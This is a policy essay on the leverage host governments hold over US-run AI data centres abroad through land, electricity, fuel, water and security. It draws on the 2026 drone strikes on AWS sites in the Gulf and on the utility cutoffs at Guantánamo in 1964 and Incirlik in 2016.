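# Host control of land, power, networks and perimeters around US-run data centres abroad

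## What the host controls and what the operator controls

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. The largest new ones mainly train and run artificial intelligence, and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate many of them outside the United States. At these sites, the company may own every server and employ everyone who has a password, while the host government owns the land, sells the electricity and polices the road to the gate. People disagree about how much power this gives the government, and much of the disagreement is about who controls which parts of the site.

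A US-run data hall is a room or building of servers that an American company administers, whoever owns the site. The host is the state where the hall is located, together with the companies that state owns or directs. Host-side infrastructure is everything the hall depends on that its operator does not control. It can include the land, the building shell, electricity, fuel, water, fibre-optic cable, the fire brigade, guards and air defence.

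The most valuable thing in a data hall is often a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly at each step. During inference, chips load the finished weights and use them to answer users' questions. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

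Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper for a longer research project, treats training as far less tied to location than inference, which benefits from being near its users. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think distance hardly matters for most AI use today, though they expect that to change with self-driving cars and industrial robots. Either way, a data centre used only for inference still holds a working copy of every model it serves, so theft is a worry there too.

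A host can use its position for coercion, disruption or covert access. Coercion is threatening to withhold or damage something to obtain a concession, such as a higher tariff or a customer's data. Disruption is stopping or degrading the data centre's work, whether or not the host demands anything in return. Covert access is secretly reaching, or listening to, the equipment, the building or the cables. Covert access conflicts with the other two aims because it works only while the operator is unaware of it. A host that is listening successfully therefore has a reason not to alert the operator by making threats or cutting the power.

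### From the fence to the racks

Several parties can share one site even where no foreign state is involved. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centres, puts one campus in Georgia at 636 megawatts for the computing equipment alone and $24.1 billion in capital cost. A developer called QTS built it, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses them. Abroad, a government joins the list. Contracts differ a good deal, but the usual division runs roughly like this:

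| Layer | What the host usually holds | What an American operator usually holds | What the host can do with its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Land and planning law; sometimes the freehold | A freehold or lease under the host's law | Coercion |
| Outer fence and guards | Police, army, air defence, public roads | Its own fence, gate staff and cameras, unless a landlord runs them | Coercion, disruption; a way in for covert access |
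| Substation and grid connection | The utility, transmission lines, the control room | Equipment on its side of the meter; backup power if it installed any | Coercion, and disruption within seconds |
| Fuel | Pipelines, depots, roads | Tanks on the site | Coercion, and disruption once the tanks are empty |
| Water and cooling | Water mains and extraction permits | Chillers, pumps, coolant | Coercion, disruption |
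| Fibre entry points | Ducts, landing stations, telecoms licences | Owned or leased fibre; encryption keys | Disruption; listening |
| Building shell | Permits, inspectors, often the landlord or contractor | Specification and fit-out | Covert access, above all during construction |
| Hall | Legal powers of search | Doors, badges, cameras | Covert access, if someone opens the door |
| Racks | Customs control over what enters and leaves | Chips, servers, physical keys | Seizure; covert access |
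| Administrator accounts | Legal orders to staff in the country | Logins that engineers can use from abroad | Coercion of the company or its employees |

Owning the land gives an operator limited protection, because a freehold rests on the host's law and the host's courts settle disputes about it. Many sites are also leased. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts almost 60% of the capacity of the big cloud and internet companies in buildings they own and the rest in leased ones. In August 2024, Synergy reported that ownership was much more common in the United States than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. An American operator is therefore more likely to have a landlord abroad than at home, and the landlord may know the building better than the operator does. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*,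 finds that governments increasingly treat large data centres as strategic national assets and shape their rules on electricity grids, cables and land purchase to attract them. Governments can also change those rules after a data centre is built.

Control of the fence is less clear, because operators often run it themselves. *Perimeter Layer*, by Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes entry gates staffed by the company's security officers, with cameras watching both officers and visitors. Microsoft describes steel and concrete fences, biometric checks inside the building, full-body metal screening before entry to the server floor, and cameras on the front and back of every rack. These measures protect against thieves and dishonest staff, but much less against a police unit with a warrant, and not at all against a drone of the kind that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. At the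 planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the host controls every layer around the data halls.

The host can disrupt a data centre most quickly by cutting its electricity. Data centres are traditionally designed to withstand occasional grid failures. Microsoft's *Datacenter architecture and infrastructure* lists several utility feeds, batteries that take over instantly, generators that start while the batteries last, on-site fuel, and contracts with local vendors for emergency deliveries. These measures can keep a site running for some time, perhaps a long time, but the deliveries depend on roads the host controls.

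Some AI halls have no backup power for their chips. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company left on-site generation and battery backup out of the power supply for the AI chips at its Atlanta site because it judged the grid there reliable enough. It claims 99.99% availability at the cost normally paid for 99.9%. That figure covers outages from causes such as storms and broken transformers, but not a supplier deliberately cutting the power. Atlanta is a US site on a US grid, and Microsoft may well build differently where it trusts the utility less, but leaving out backup would save money elsewhere too.

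The need for cooling shortens the time further. Vertiv, which has a commercial interest because it sells power and cooling equipment, warns that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second and shut down when a liquid-cooling system's pumps lose power. Vertiv adds that most such systems have no dedicated backup supply. Without one, batteries that keep the servers running are of little use.

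Generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, mostly replaces dependence on the utility with dependence on other suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that gas turbines need fuel deliveries and maintenance. They add that on-site generation works well for hundreds of megawatts but less well for the gigawatt campuses now being planned, and that most operators see it as a temporary measure until they get a grid connection. Where one state owns both the gas company and the grid, an operator gains little independence by running its own turbines.

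The host is not always the only party that can affect its power supply. A Baker Institute paper (2025) argues that entities linked to China can "potentially influence" power grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia. Such influence falls short of control, but it means that a friendly host might not be able to guarantee its own electricity.

A host also has a technical reason to be cautious about cutting the power. Heyes describes how several data centres in Virginia disconnected at once in March 2025, leaving the grid with a sharp surplus that forced its operators to cut generation quickly. A host that disconnected a very large campus without warning would presumably face the same problem, and in a small country the campus would be a larger share of the load. Reducing the supply gradually would avoid the problem and would also suit a host that was bargaining.

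Inside the data centre, the operator has more control. It controls the doors, the keys and the chips, and its administrators can start jobs, move data and revoke permissions from another continent. The host's best ways to gain access are through people, the law, or anything built into the walls before the operator arrived. In interviews published in late 2024 by Transformer, an AI policy publication, Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND said he expected model weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad, and Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said the United States has less capacity there to investigate and prevent theft. These were expert judgements, not based on a measured rate of theft.

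### Washington's lever and the host's

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the operator's nationality. It reviews 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. An American operator therefore gives Washington a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for regulating what happens in a data centre in another country. Operators could keep records of who uses the chips, check AI companies' promises about that use, and enforce rules.

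The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers weighted each project by reported investment as a proxy for computing capacity. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the $360 billion in the dataset. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the investment. The researchers then combined the 48% share with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. This gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76% of global capacity potentially within US legal reach.

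The study itself describes that last figure as rough. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, and excluding that portion raises the American share to about 75%. Poor data on China, by contrast, makes the American share look too high. Data collection also ended before May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the study omits the projects that are now most disputed.

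The larger difficulty is that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. As Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, its ability to compel access or restrict use depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Their dataset also offers some evidence that hosts can disrupt projects with little effort. About 12% of the projects met serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country or shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

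The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urges Washington to include, and ideally favour, US-operated cloud services when it promotes AI exports to countries that are not close allies, partly because it considers them more secure than sales of hardware alone. That is plausible for the chips and accounts, which the operator controls, but these are also the countries where an American company has most reason to worry about who controls the substation.

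Brookings gives more weight to what the host controls. It warns that if a significant part of the American AI industry comes to depend on facilities abroad, host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. It says hosts could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make it hard to unwind. Brookings treats this leverage as separate from legal jurisdiction and from physical vulnerability to attack, which no agreement with a host can remove. It also allows that the risks vary with the kind of work, the host's alignment and whether an American or a foreign company operates the data centre. The argument is a forecast, and the paper describes no host that has used such leverage. It calls its main comparison, with the concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan, imperfect.

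IT equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, and ordinary AI chips are portable. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are easy enough to carry that people can smuggle them. An operator on bad terms with its host could in principle remove the chips, if customs let them leave, but it could not take the powered building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 24 months on average to get from approval to running chips in the United States, and about 22 in the UAE, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. They also estimate that a 100-megawatt site with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. The prospect of losing that revenue while building a replacement gives the host considerable leverage, unless the operator has spare capacity elsewhere. Such capacity may be scarce, since Microsoft's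 chief executive has named power as the company's biggest constraint.

The same authors see limits on the host's power. The host does not automatically control the models that a company trains on its soil, it depends on foreign suppliers for the hardware, and a model running locally falls behind without updates from its provider. They still think that even a single-digit share of the world's supply would do real harm "if it can credibly be taken offline". I think a host would struggle to make that threat credible more than once, because it would lose the tax revenue and the next investor along with the concession. A smaller, quiet demand over a tariff or a permit carries less risk and may be the more likely form of coercion.

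Richardson's group and Brookings can both be right, because they describe control over different parts of the system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, decide, validate the decision and act on it. By that definition, the operator is sovereign over the racks and the host over the substation. The host can stop the machines on its own but cannot make them do useful work. Washington can order the company to lock the accounts, but it cannot keep the power on.

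To learn from a real episode, one has to ask what the host could have done with the layers it held, what it did, and how the operator could respond. An operator can move work to other data centres. Inference moves fairly easily if they have spare capacity, but a large training run needs another large cluster. Microsoft copies data to distant sites, but it pairs its regions inside the same data-residency boundary, so if a customer's data must stay in the country, the backup site may have the same host. An operator can also lock out an intruder. AWS, for example, describes systems that automatically disable a server after a breach. The operator can withhold updates and new chips too, though the harm builds slowly. The order of events matters a great deal, because nobody can remotely wipe a machine once its power is cut, and the data on its disks, encrypted or not, stays in the building.

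## Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, something hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut all electricity to the building, including the supply from its generators, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Over the next day, AWS lost power at a second site in the UAE and at one in Bahrain. It eventually blamed drones for the damage at all three. Neither government had any apparent quarrel with Amazon, so the episode shows how much an operator depends even on a host that is trying to help.

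AWS reported events on a public status page as they unfolded. The times below are UAE time, an hour ahead of Bahrain. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, which AWS keeps apart from other zones so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. AWS calls a cluster of zones a region, and has one in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

| UAE time | What happened or what AWS reported |
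|---|---|
| 1 March, about 16:30 | Objects strike a data centre in one UAE zone, causing sparks and fire |
| 16:51 | First notice: AWS is investigating unspecified issues |
| 17:19 | AWS reports a "localized power issue" in that zone |
| 21:41 | AWS discloses the fire, the shutdown of mains and generators, and the wait for permission |
| 2 March, 04:26 | AWS has no estimate for restoring power |
| 09:56 | AWS reports errors in one Bahrain zone |
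| 09:59 | AWS reports new connectivity problems in the UAE |
| 10:46 | AWS confirms that a second UAE zone has lost power; customers cannot start new servers anywhere in the region |
| 14:53 | AWS reports high failure rates in its main storage service |
| 18:22 | AWS expects recovery to take at least a day |
| 3 March, 04:19 | AWS confirms drone strikes: two direct hits in the UAE and one close to a site in Bahrain |
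| 16:58 | Customers can read newly stored data again; much of the older data depends on repairs |
| 20:14 | AWS ends its regular public updates on the UAE and starts notifying affected customers directly |

The first public mention of a fire came more than five hours after the strike, and AWS confirmed that drones were responsible about 36 hours after the strike. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) appeared within hours of that confirmation. Before AWS mentioned the fire, a customer reading the status page could not have told a drone strike from a broken transformer or a deliberate cut by the utility. If a host shut down a data hall and did not admit it, customers would likewise be unable to identify the cause, at least until the operator chose to explain.

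### The fire department and the generators

AWS said the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire. Five hours after the strike, AWS was "still awaiting permission" to restore power.

The backup generators had to be shut off along with the mains, because they start automatically when the grid supply fails and could have made the building live again while people were spraying water into it. Webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026) lists this "hard power off" of both mains and backup systems among the reasons one fire grew into a regional crisis.

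Backup equipment protects an operator against a shortage of electricity, but here the fire department controlled whether anyone could use electricity in the building. The amount of fuel in the tanks, which matters when a government cuts the mains, made no difference. An on-site gas turbine would not have helped either, since the crew could have shut that down too.

It is hard to tell how much of the outage was due to the host's order and how much to the damage. At 02:28 on 2 March, AWS still expected to restore power within several hours. By that evening it was describing repairs to the buildings, cooling and power systems, along with "coordination with local authorities" and safety checks for its staff. AWS did not mention the permission again in its later public notices. The order probably delayed recovery by hours or days, while the damage has delayed it by months. Nothing in the public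 accounts suggests that the UAE used the order to ask for anything, and any competent fire service would have given a similar one.

A less friendly host could use the same authority to close a data hall on fire-safety grounds. The operator would then have to argue that the building was safe while officials insisted it was not. At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt AI site, each day of closure would mean more than $6 million in lost revenue. A safety order might also be easier to defend in public than cutting electricity at the substation.

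The emergency also gave outsiders a reason to enter, since firefighters, police and structural inspectors may all need to get into a damaged building. A fire is one of the few occasions when an operator guarding model weights could hardly refuse them entry, and cameras and electronic locks stop working when their own batteries run out. The public accounts contain no suggestion that anyone in the UAE or Bahrain tampered with a server.

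### Three zones in one country

The UAE region had three zones. Zones are separated "by a meaningful distance" but are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which keeps connections between them fast, according to the Associated Press report *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026).

The design relies on zones failing for unrelated reasons. If each zone is down one day in a thousand and the failures are independent, at least two of the three would be down on the same day about once in 900 years. Failures during an air raid are not independent, because an attacker who strikes one site may well strike another. The second UAE zone failed about 17 hours after the first. AWS's first notice of trouble in Bahrain and its notice of fresh trouble in the UAE came three minutes apart, which would fit a single wave of attacks.

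AWS built its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally overnight after the first strike. After the second zone failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data. The third zone was still running but could not simply take over. Customers leaving the first damaged zone had already lengthened the wait for new servers, and after the second failure AWS restricted starting new servers across the region. The console that customers use to manage their systems also partly stopped working. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the AP that AWS can normally absorb the loss of a single data centre, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

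Spreading equipment across zones in the UAE does not protect an operator from the host government, which has authority over every zone and could order them all to close at once. Only capacity in another country avoids that risk. AWS told customers to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe", but it did so because two zones were damaged and repairs were expected to take at least a day. Customers whose data must by law stay in the country may not be able to follow that advice.

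These sites are an imperfect comparison for an AI campus because they were general-purpose cloud regions. AWS did, though, list Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, among the disrupted services in both countries. A large training run is harder to move than inference. It usually depends on all its chips working in step at one site, so damage to a single building could stop the whole run, with no second zone to take over.

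### What stayed offline

The attacks disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its app and platforms were unavailable because of a regional IT disruption, but did not name AWS. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz.

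The same article summarises an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. One building in Dubai took a direct hit and suffered significant structural damage. Fourteen racks of servers were out of service and five more were affected, water from the firefighting had got in, and the cooling had failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a small fire, and a third had network trouble. This account is second-hand, and the indirect hit does not quite match AWS's public statement that drones struck two UAE sites directly. If the rack count is right, the drone damaged only a small share of the servers in a large data centre, but losing the cooling and power would have been enough to stop the rest. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told the Financial Times that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers can take it fully offline.

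The outages grew worse as the war continued. In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 30 April it described Bahrain as unavailable and the UAE as unable to run customers' applications reliably, suspended the relevant charges, and said repairs would take several months. On 15 September it said it could not restore anything held only in its Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone that drones had hit. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, including one that had worked normally in March.

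In Bahrain, customers had about a month between the first zone failing and the whole region going offline, and AWS said most of them moved their data in that time. In September, the database company MongoDB told customers that databases still in Bahrain could no longer be moved or restored from backups there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). AWS has promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027 but has given no date for reopening either region. In mid-November, its status page still showed both as disrupted.

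An AI company would be less likely to lose its models this way, because it can keep copies of the weights, and regular saves of an unfinished training run, in other countries. The chips and the powered building would be much harder to replace. Repairs in the Gulf also depended on shipping. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) cites reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data-centre projects there.

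The ruined sites pose a different confidentiality problem, because disks that the operator can no longer wipe may stay there for months while local crews come and go. AWS has not said publicly what it did with the disks.

### Who defends a private data centre

Iran attacked the sites. The UAE and Bahrain were responsible for defending their airspace and for dealing with the fires when drones got through. AWS was responsible only for keeping out intruders on the ground.

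404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the Emirati military counted two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones in the first days. Even if the UAE had stopped 95% of the drones, a rate chosen only for illustration, at least 27 would have got through. A military under that kind of attack has to choose what to defend first, and a foreign company's data centre competes with airports, power stations and air bases. A host that wanted to put pressure on an operator could quietly give its buildings lower priority, and the operator would struggle to prove it. There is no sign that either the UAE or Bahrain did this.

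It is unclear whether either government owed Amazon any specific protection. Many investment treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security", but arbitrators have generally read that as a duty to take reasonable care, not a guarantee against attack. An operator covered by such a treaty might win compensation years later if it could show that the host had been negligent.

The operator has few options of its own. In the United States, federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company commits a crime if it shoots one down. Private radio jamming is also illegal. In the Gulf, a foreign company would almost certainly need the host's permission to install jammers or interceptors. It can more easily put walls and netting around its chillers and generators, bury equipment or spread it out, although the host issues the building permits. The UAE is considering dispersed and underground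 construction for its planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the Guardian that building more in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". The host's forces would presumably run such a system, or American forces would run it with the host's consent, and either arrangement would tie the operator more closely to the host.

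Kahn reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain strike in March was deliberate and meant to identify the role of data centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any military work. The drone landed near the Bahrain site and did not hit it, so the damage alone does not show what Iran was aiming at.

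Iran's explanation for the attacks changed over time. After it struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, its Revolutionary Guards called the attack retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians and the first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that Civil Defence crews had fought a fire there and said the authorities were "taking measures" at the site, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July the Guards claimed several more strikes on Amazon in Bahrain. When NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain* reported one of these claims, neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented.

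EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Oracle is adding sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but an executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company was reluctant to explain where they all are. Withholding the locations may slow down an outside attacker, but it does not hide a site from the host, which issues the permits and supplies the power.

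Iran has since threatened the hosts themselves. In October 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments, funds and firms in the region to give nothing to AI or data companies that he accused of aiding attacks: "No finance, equity, land, and energy." Those who helped would face what he called enforcement. The host controls the land and energy at a US-run data hall. A government that feared further strikes could withdraw them to protect itself, even if it wanted nothing from the American company and had no complaint against it.

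## Utilities cut off at US bases: Guantánamo in 1964 and Incirlik in 2016

Host governments have withheld utilities from American sites. In February 1964 Cuba stopped the fresh water supply to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. In July 2016 Turkey cut the mains electricity to Incirlik Air Base, from which American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq. Both bases kept working, Guantánamo by shipping in water and Incirlik by running generators. Military bases differ from data halls in many ways, but these cases give some idea of how quickly stored supplies run down and what it takes to replace them.

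### Water at Guantánamo

On 2 February 1964 the US Coast Guard found four Cuban fishing boats less than two miles off the Dry Tortugas, small islands west of Key West, Florida, and seized them. President Lyndon Johnson remarked that it "doesn't amount to much one way or the other", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair. Cuba demanded the crews back. Time reported that Washington seemed willing to let them go, but Florida insisted on its right to prosecute them.

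Cuba cut off the base's water on 6 February. Most of it came from a pumping station on the Yateras River, a few miles outside the base. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Dry Pipes, Liberated Water, and Struggles for Legitimacy*, Fidel Castro said he would restore the supply only if the fishermen were released, but offered to let water through for one hour a day on humanitarian grounds. The base's commander, Rear Admiral John Bulkeley, refused the offer. The White House (1964) complained that Cuba had deliberately broken a 1938 supply agreement, which Castro had personally supported in 1958. It took the complaint to other governments in the Americas but relied on ships to keep the base supplied.

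The base had about 14 million gallons (53 million litres) of water in storage, a week's supply at its normal rate of about 2 million gallons a day, according to *The 1964 Water Crisis*, a chapter of the base's own history. Bulkeley limited homes to three hours of running water a day and closed the laundries and swimming pools. Barges brought water from Jamaica, and two tankers shuttled from Florida until late summer, delivering 293 million gallons between them.

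A permanent water supply took ten months. The US government dismantled a desalination plant in California, shipped it to Cuba and had it producing water by 26 July. With two more units, the base could make 2.25 million gallons a day by 6 December, at a cost of about $10 million. The base was already generating electricity with 17 old diesel generators, which it was about to replace with two turbines, so Cuba had less to gain by cutting off its power.

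The base also relied on Cuba for labour, employing about 2,500 Cubans who commuted through the gate each day. Johnson worried that if Castro could stop the water, "tomorrow he can cut off our people". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to dismiss the Cubans. Attorney General Robert Kennedy thought that was an overreaction that would punish loyal employees, and the CIA director, John McCone, warned that other countries with American bases might fear the same treatment in a dispute, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Johnson sided with McNamara. The base dismissed more than 2,000 Cubans and hired 700 Jamaicans to replace some of them.

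Cuba did get the fishermen back. A Florida judge acquitted the crews and fined the four captains $500 each, according to Time's *End of the Water War*. It is unclear how much the water cutoff contributed, because Johnson had told Senator Richard Russell that most of his advisers thought the Coast Guard should never have seized the boats. If the threat worked at all, Cuba won something that Washington was already inclined to give. Cuba lost a customer that paid about $14,000 a month, thousands of jobs that brought in dollars, and any further use of the threat. Time's *Ready for Anything* reported that the Navy would not take Cuban water even if Castro turned it back on.

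If a host cut the power to a data hall, the operator would probably draw the same lesson, as would other companies considering a site there. But the operator would differ from the base at Guantánamo in how long it needed to act on that lesson. Guantánamo had a harbour under American control and a week of water in its tanks, so McNamara could tell the president within hours that "we're in no trouble" militarily, though he called the political effect "dynamite", in the recording the Miller Center published as *I Think It's Dynamite*.

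### Electricity at Incirlik

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) reports that the control tower lost power while American aircraft from Incirlik were over Syria and Iraq, and that the base started its generators to get the tower working again. Turkey cut the mains supply to the base at about 7:30 the next morning, Stars and Stripes reported, and closed the surrounding airspace.

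Accounts differ on how long Incirlik was without mains power. U.S. European Command's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* dates the outage from 16 to 22 July. The heading of a series of articles by the base's public affairs office refers to an "eight day" outage, but one of those articles says power returned six days after the cut. Brink (2016), in *Incirlik Commissary supports base during commercial power outage in Turkey*, counts seven days on generators. The figures probably describe the same outage. From 16 to 22 July is six days, or seven if both dates are counted, and eight if 15 July is also included because the tower lost power that night.

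Closing the airspace did more immediate harm than cutting the electricity. No American aircraft could take off on Saturday 16 July. Turkey reopened the airspace on Sunday, and flights resumed with the base on generator power. The coalition had meanwhile launched strikes from other bases in the region, although officials would not say how many, according to *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power* (Baldor, 2016). These flights needed extra refuelling in the air because the bases were further from the targets.

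American officials described the effect as small. Peter Cook, the Pentagon's press secretary, said on 18 July that the lack of mains power was not limiting operations but could over time. After the power returned, a coalition spokesman called the effect on the fighting "exceedingly minimal", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*. Officials had reasons to play down the effect, since they would not have wanted to reveal a weakness. But defence officials also told CNN they were doing "prudent planning" in case they had to move operations out of Incirlik altogether, according to Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base*.

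The main difficulty was fuel. European Command said there was enough to carry out the mission, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James later said the reserves were too small to power the whole base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*. Both statements can be true, because the base left less important buildings without power. Some personnel slept on cots at their workplaces, which had air conditioning.

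According to *39th LRS fuels mission* (Rumbaugh, 2016), trucks drove around the base day and night to refill the generators, and after two days the fuel crews began to worry about the storage tanks. The Air Force sent a C-5M, its largest cargo aircraft, with about 5,500 gallons (21,000 litres) of fuel, which is less than a large road tanker carries.

*39th CS keeps comm channels open* (Sanders, 2016) reports that during the outage, some relay stations carrying the base's phone and computer traffic had generator trouble, and one had no generator. Because contractors were absent, the base called in more than 50 airmen from elsewhere in Europe to maintain generators and keep the water and sewage systems running. Data-centre operators test their generators regularly, but few of these tests last a week or simulate maintenance contractors being unable to reach the site.

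### Why Turkey cut the power

Erdoğan told CNN that Turkey had cut the power at all its military bases to make it harder for conspirators to use them, Baldor reported. Turkey had good reason to worry about Incirlik. A Turkish tanker took off from there to refuel the F-16s that bombed the parliament, and Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2016) reported little evidence, apart from the refuelling, that people at Incirlik had joined the plot. Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government Turkish newspaper, later reported a defence ministry finding that the tanker's pilots had ignored orders to return to base. Much of this evidence comes from the Turkish government, which had an interest in linking the base to the plot.

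Erdoğan was also pressing the United States to hand over Fethullah Gülen, a cleric in Pennsylvania whom he blamed for the coup attempt. Gülen denied any part in it. Erdoğan made the demand on the Saturday the power went off. His prime minister said any country standing by Gülen would be at war with Turkey, according to Reuters' *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016).

The security explanation accounts for why the outage began better than for why it lasted so long. By Sunday Turkey had detained Van and reopened the airspace, so aircraft could fly from the base, yet the power stayed off for five more days. On Monday Cook referred reporters to Turkish officials for an explanation, and Turkey's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Stars and Stripes. But Turkish police were still coming onto the base to arrest people that week, so the government evidently did not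 think the danger had passed.

There is little direct evidence that Turkey delayed restoring power to put pressure on the US over Gülen, and it did not publicly link the two. When the power came back on 22 July, Gülen was still in Pennsylvania and Turkey was preparing to send two ministers to Washington to press for his extradition, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Turk slams cleric's U.S. domicile*. In early August Erdoğan was still complaining about the delay in extraditing him. If Erdoğan had been using the electricity as leverage, he gave it up without securing the extradition.

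Turkey may still have put private pressure on the United States. The American and Turkish defence ministers discussed Incirlik by phone on 19 July, and US officials refused to say whether the power cut came up. It would help to know whether Turkey reconnected its other bases earlier, which would suggest that it was treating the Americans differently. On the available evidence, security best explains the cut, and pressure over Gülen is a possible but unproven reason for the delay in restoring power.

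An operator in the same position would not know whether a concession would restore its power, or whether anyone had asked for one, but it might offer one anyway. A host could therefore gain some leverage from an ambiguous cut while keeping an explanation that the operator would find embarrassing to challenge.

The coup also shows that the host may split into rival groups. According to the government, the officer in charge of the base sided with the coup plotters on 15 July. He asked the Americans for asylum, but they reportedly told him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. During a coup, an operator might receive contradictory orders from two groups that each claim to be the government, or lose electricity because one group wants to stop the other from using the grid.

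### Fifty tankers a day

A data hall would burn through fuel much faster than Incirlik did. Take a hall with 200 megawatts of computing equipment that draws about 240 megawatts once cooling and other losses are included. Diesel contains roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of energy per litre, and a large generator turns a little under 40% of that into electricity, so it needs about 0.26 litres for each kilowatt-hour. Over a day:

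240,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.26 litres = about 1.5 million litres

Supplying 1.5 million litres of diesel a day would take 50 tankers of 30,000 litres each, or one every 29 minutes, day and night. Two days' supply would need 3 million litres of storage, and a week-long power cut like Incirlik's would take about 350 deliveries. Every tanker would have to use the host's roads, probably after loading at a depot in the same country. The host could stop them with a police checkpoint, a ban on night-time lorries or an order reserving diesel for hospitals.

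Flying the fuel in would be impractical. One C-5M load would run the data hall for about 20 minutes, so the hall would need about 72 flights a day.

Running less of the hall changes the picture:

| What stays on | Electricity needed | Diesel per day | 30,000-litre tankers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hall | 240 MW | 1.5 million litres | 50 |
| Half the hall | 120 MW | 750,000 litres | 25 |
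| Door locks, cameras, network equipment and a few storage servers | 5 MW (assumed) | 31,000 litres | 1 |

Incirlik saved fuel by switching off the less important buildings. An AI hall has few of those because most of its electricity goes to the chips. Any substantial saving therefore means stopping work that customers pay for. But an ordinary operator could manage the option in the last row. A 450,000-litre tank would keep the locks, cameras and remote connections working for two weeks, and engineers abroad could use that time to copy what they need and erase the rest.

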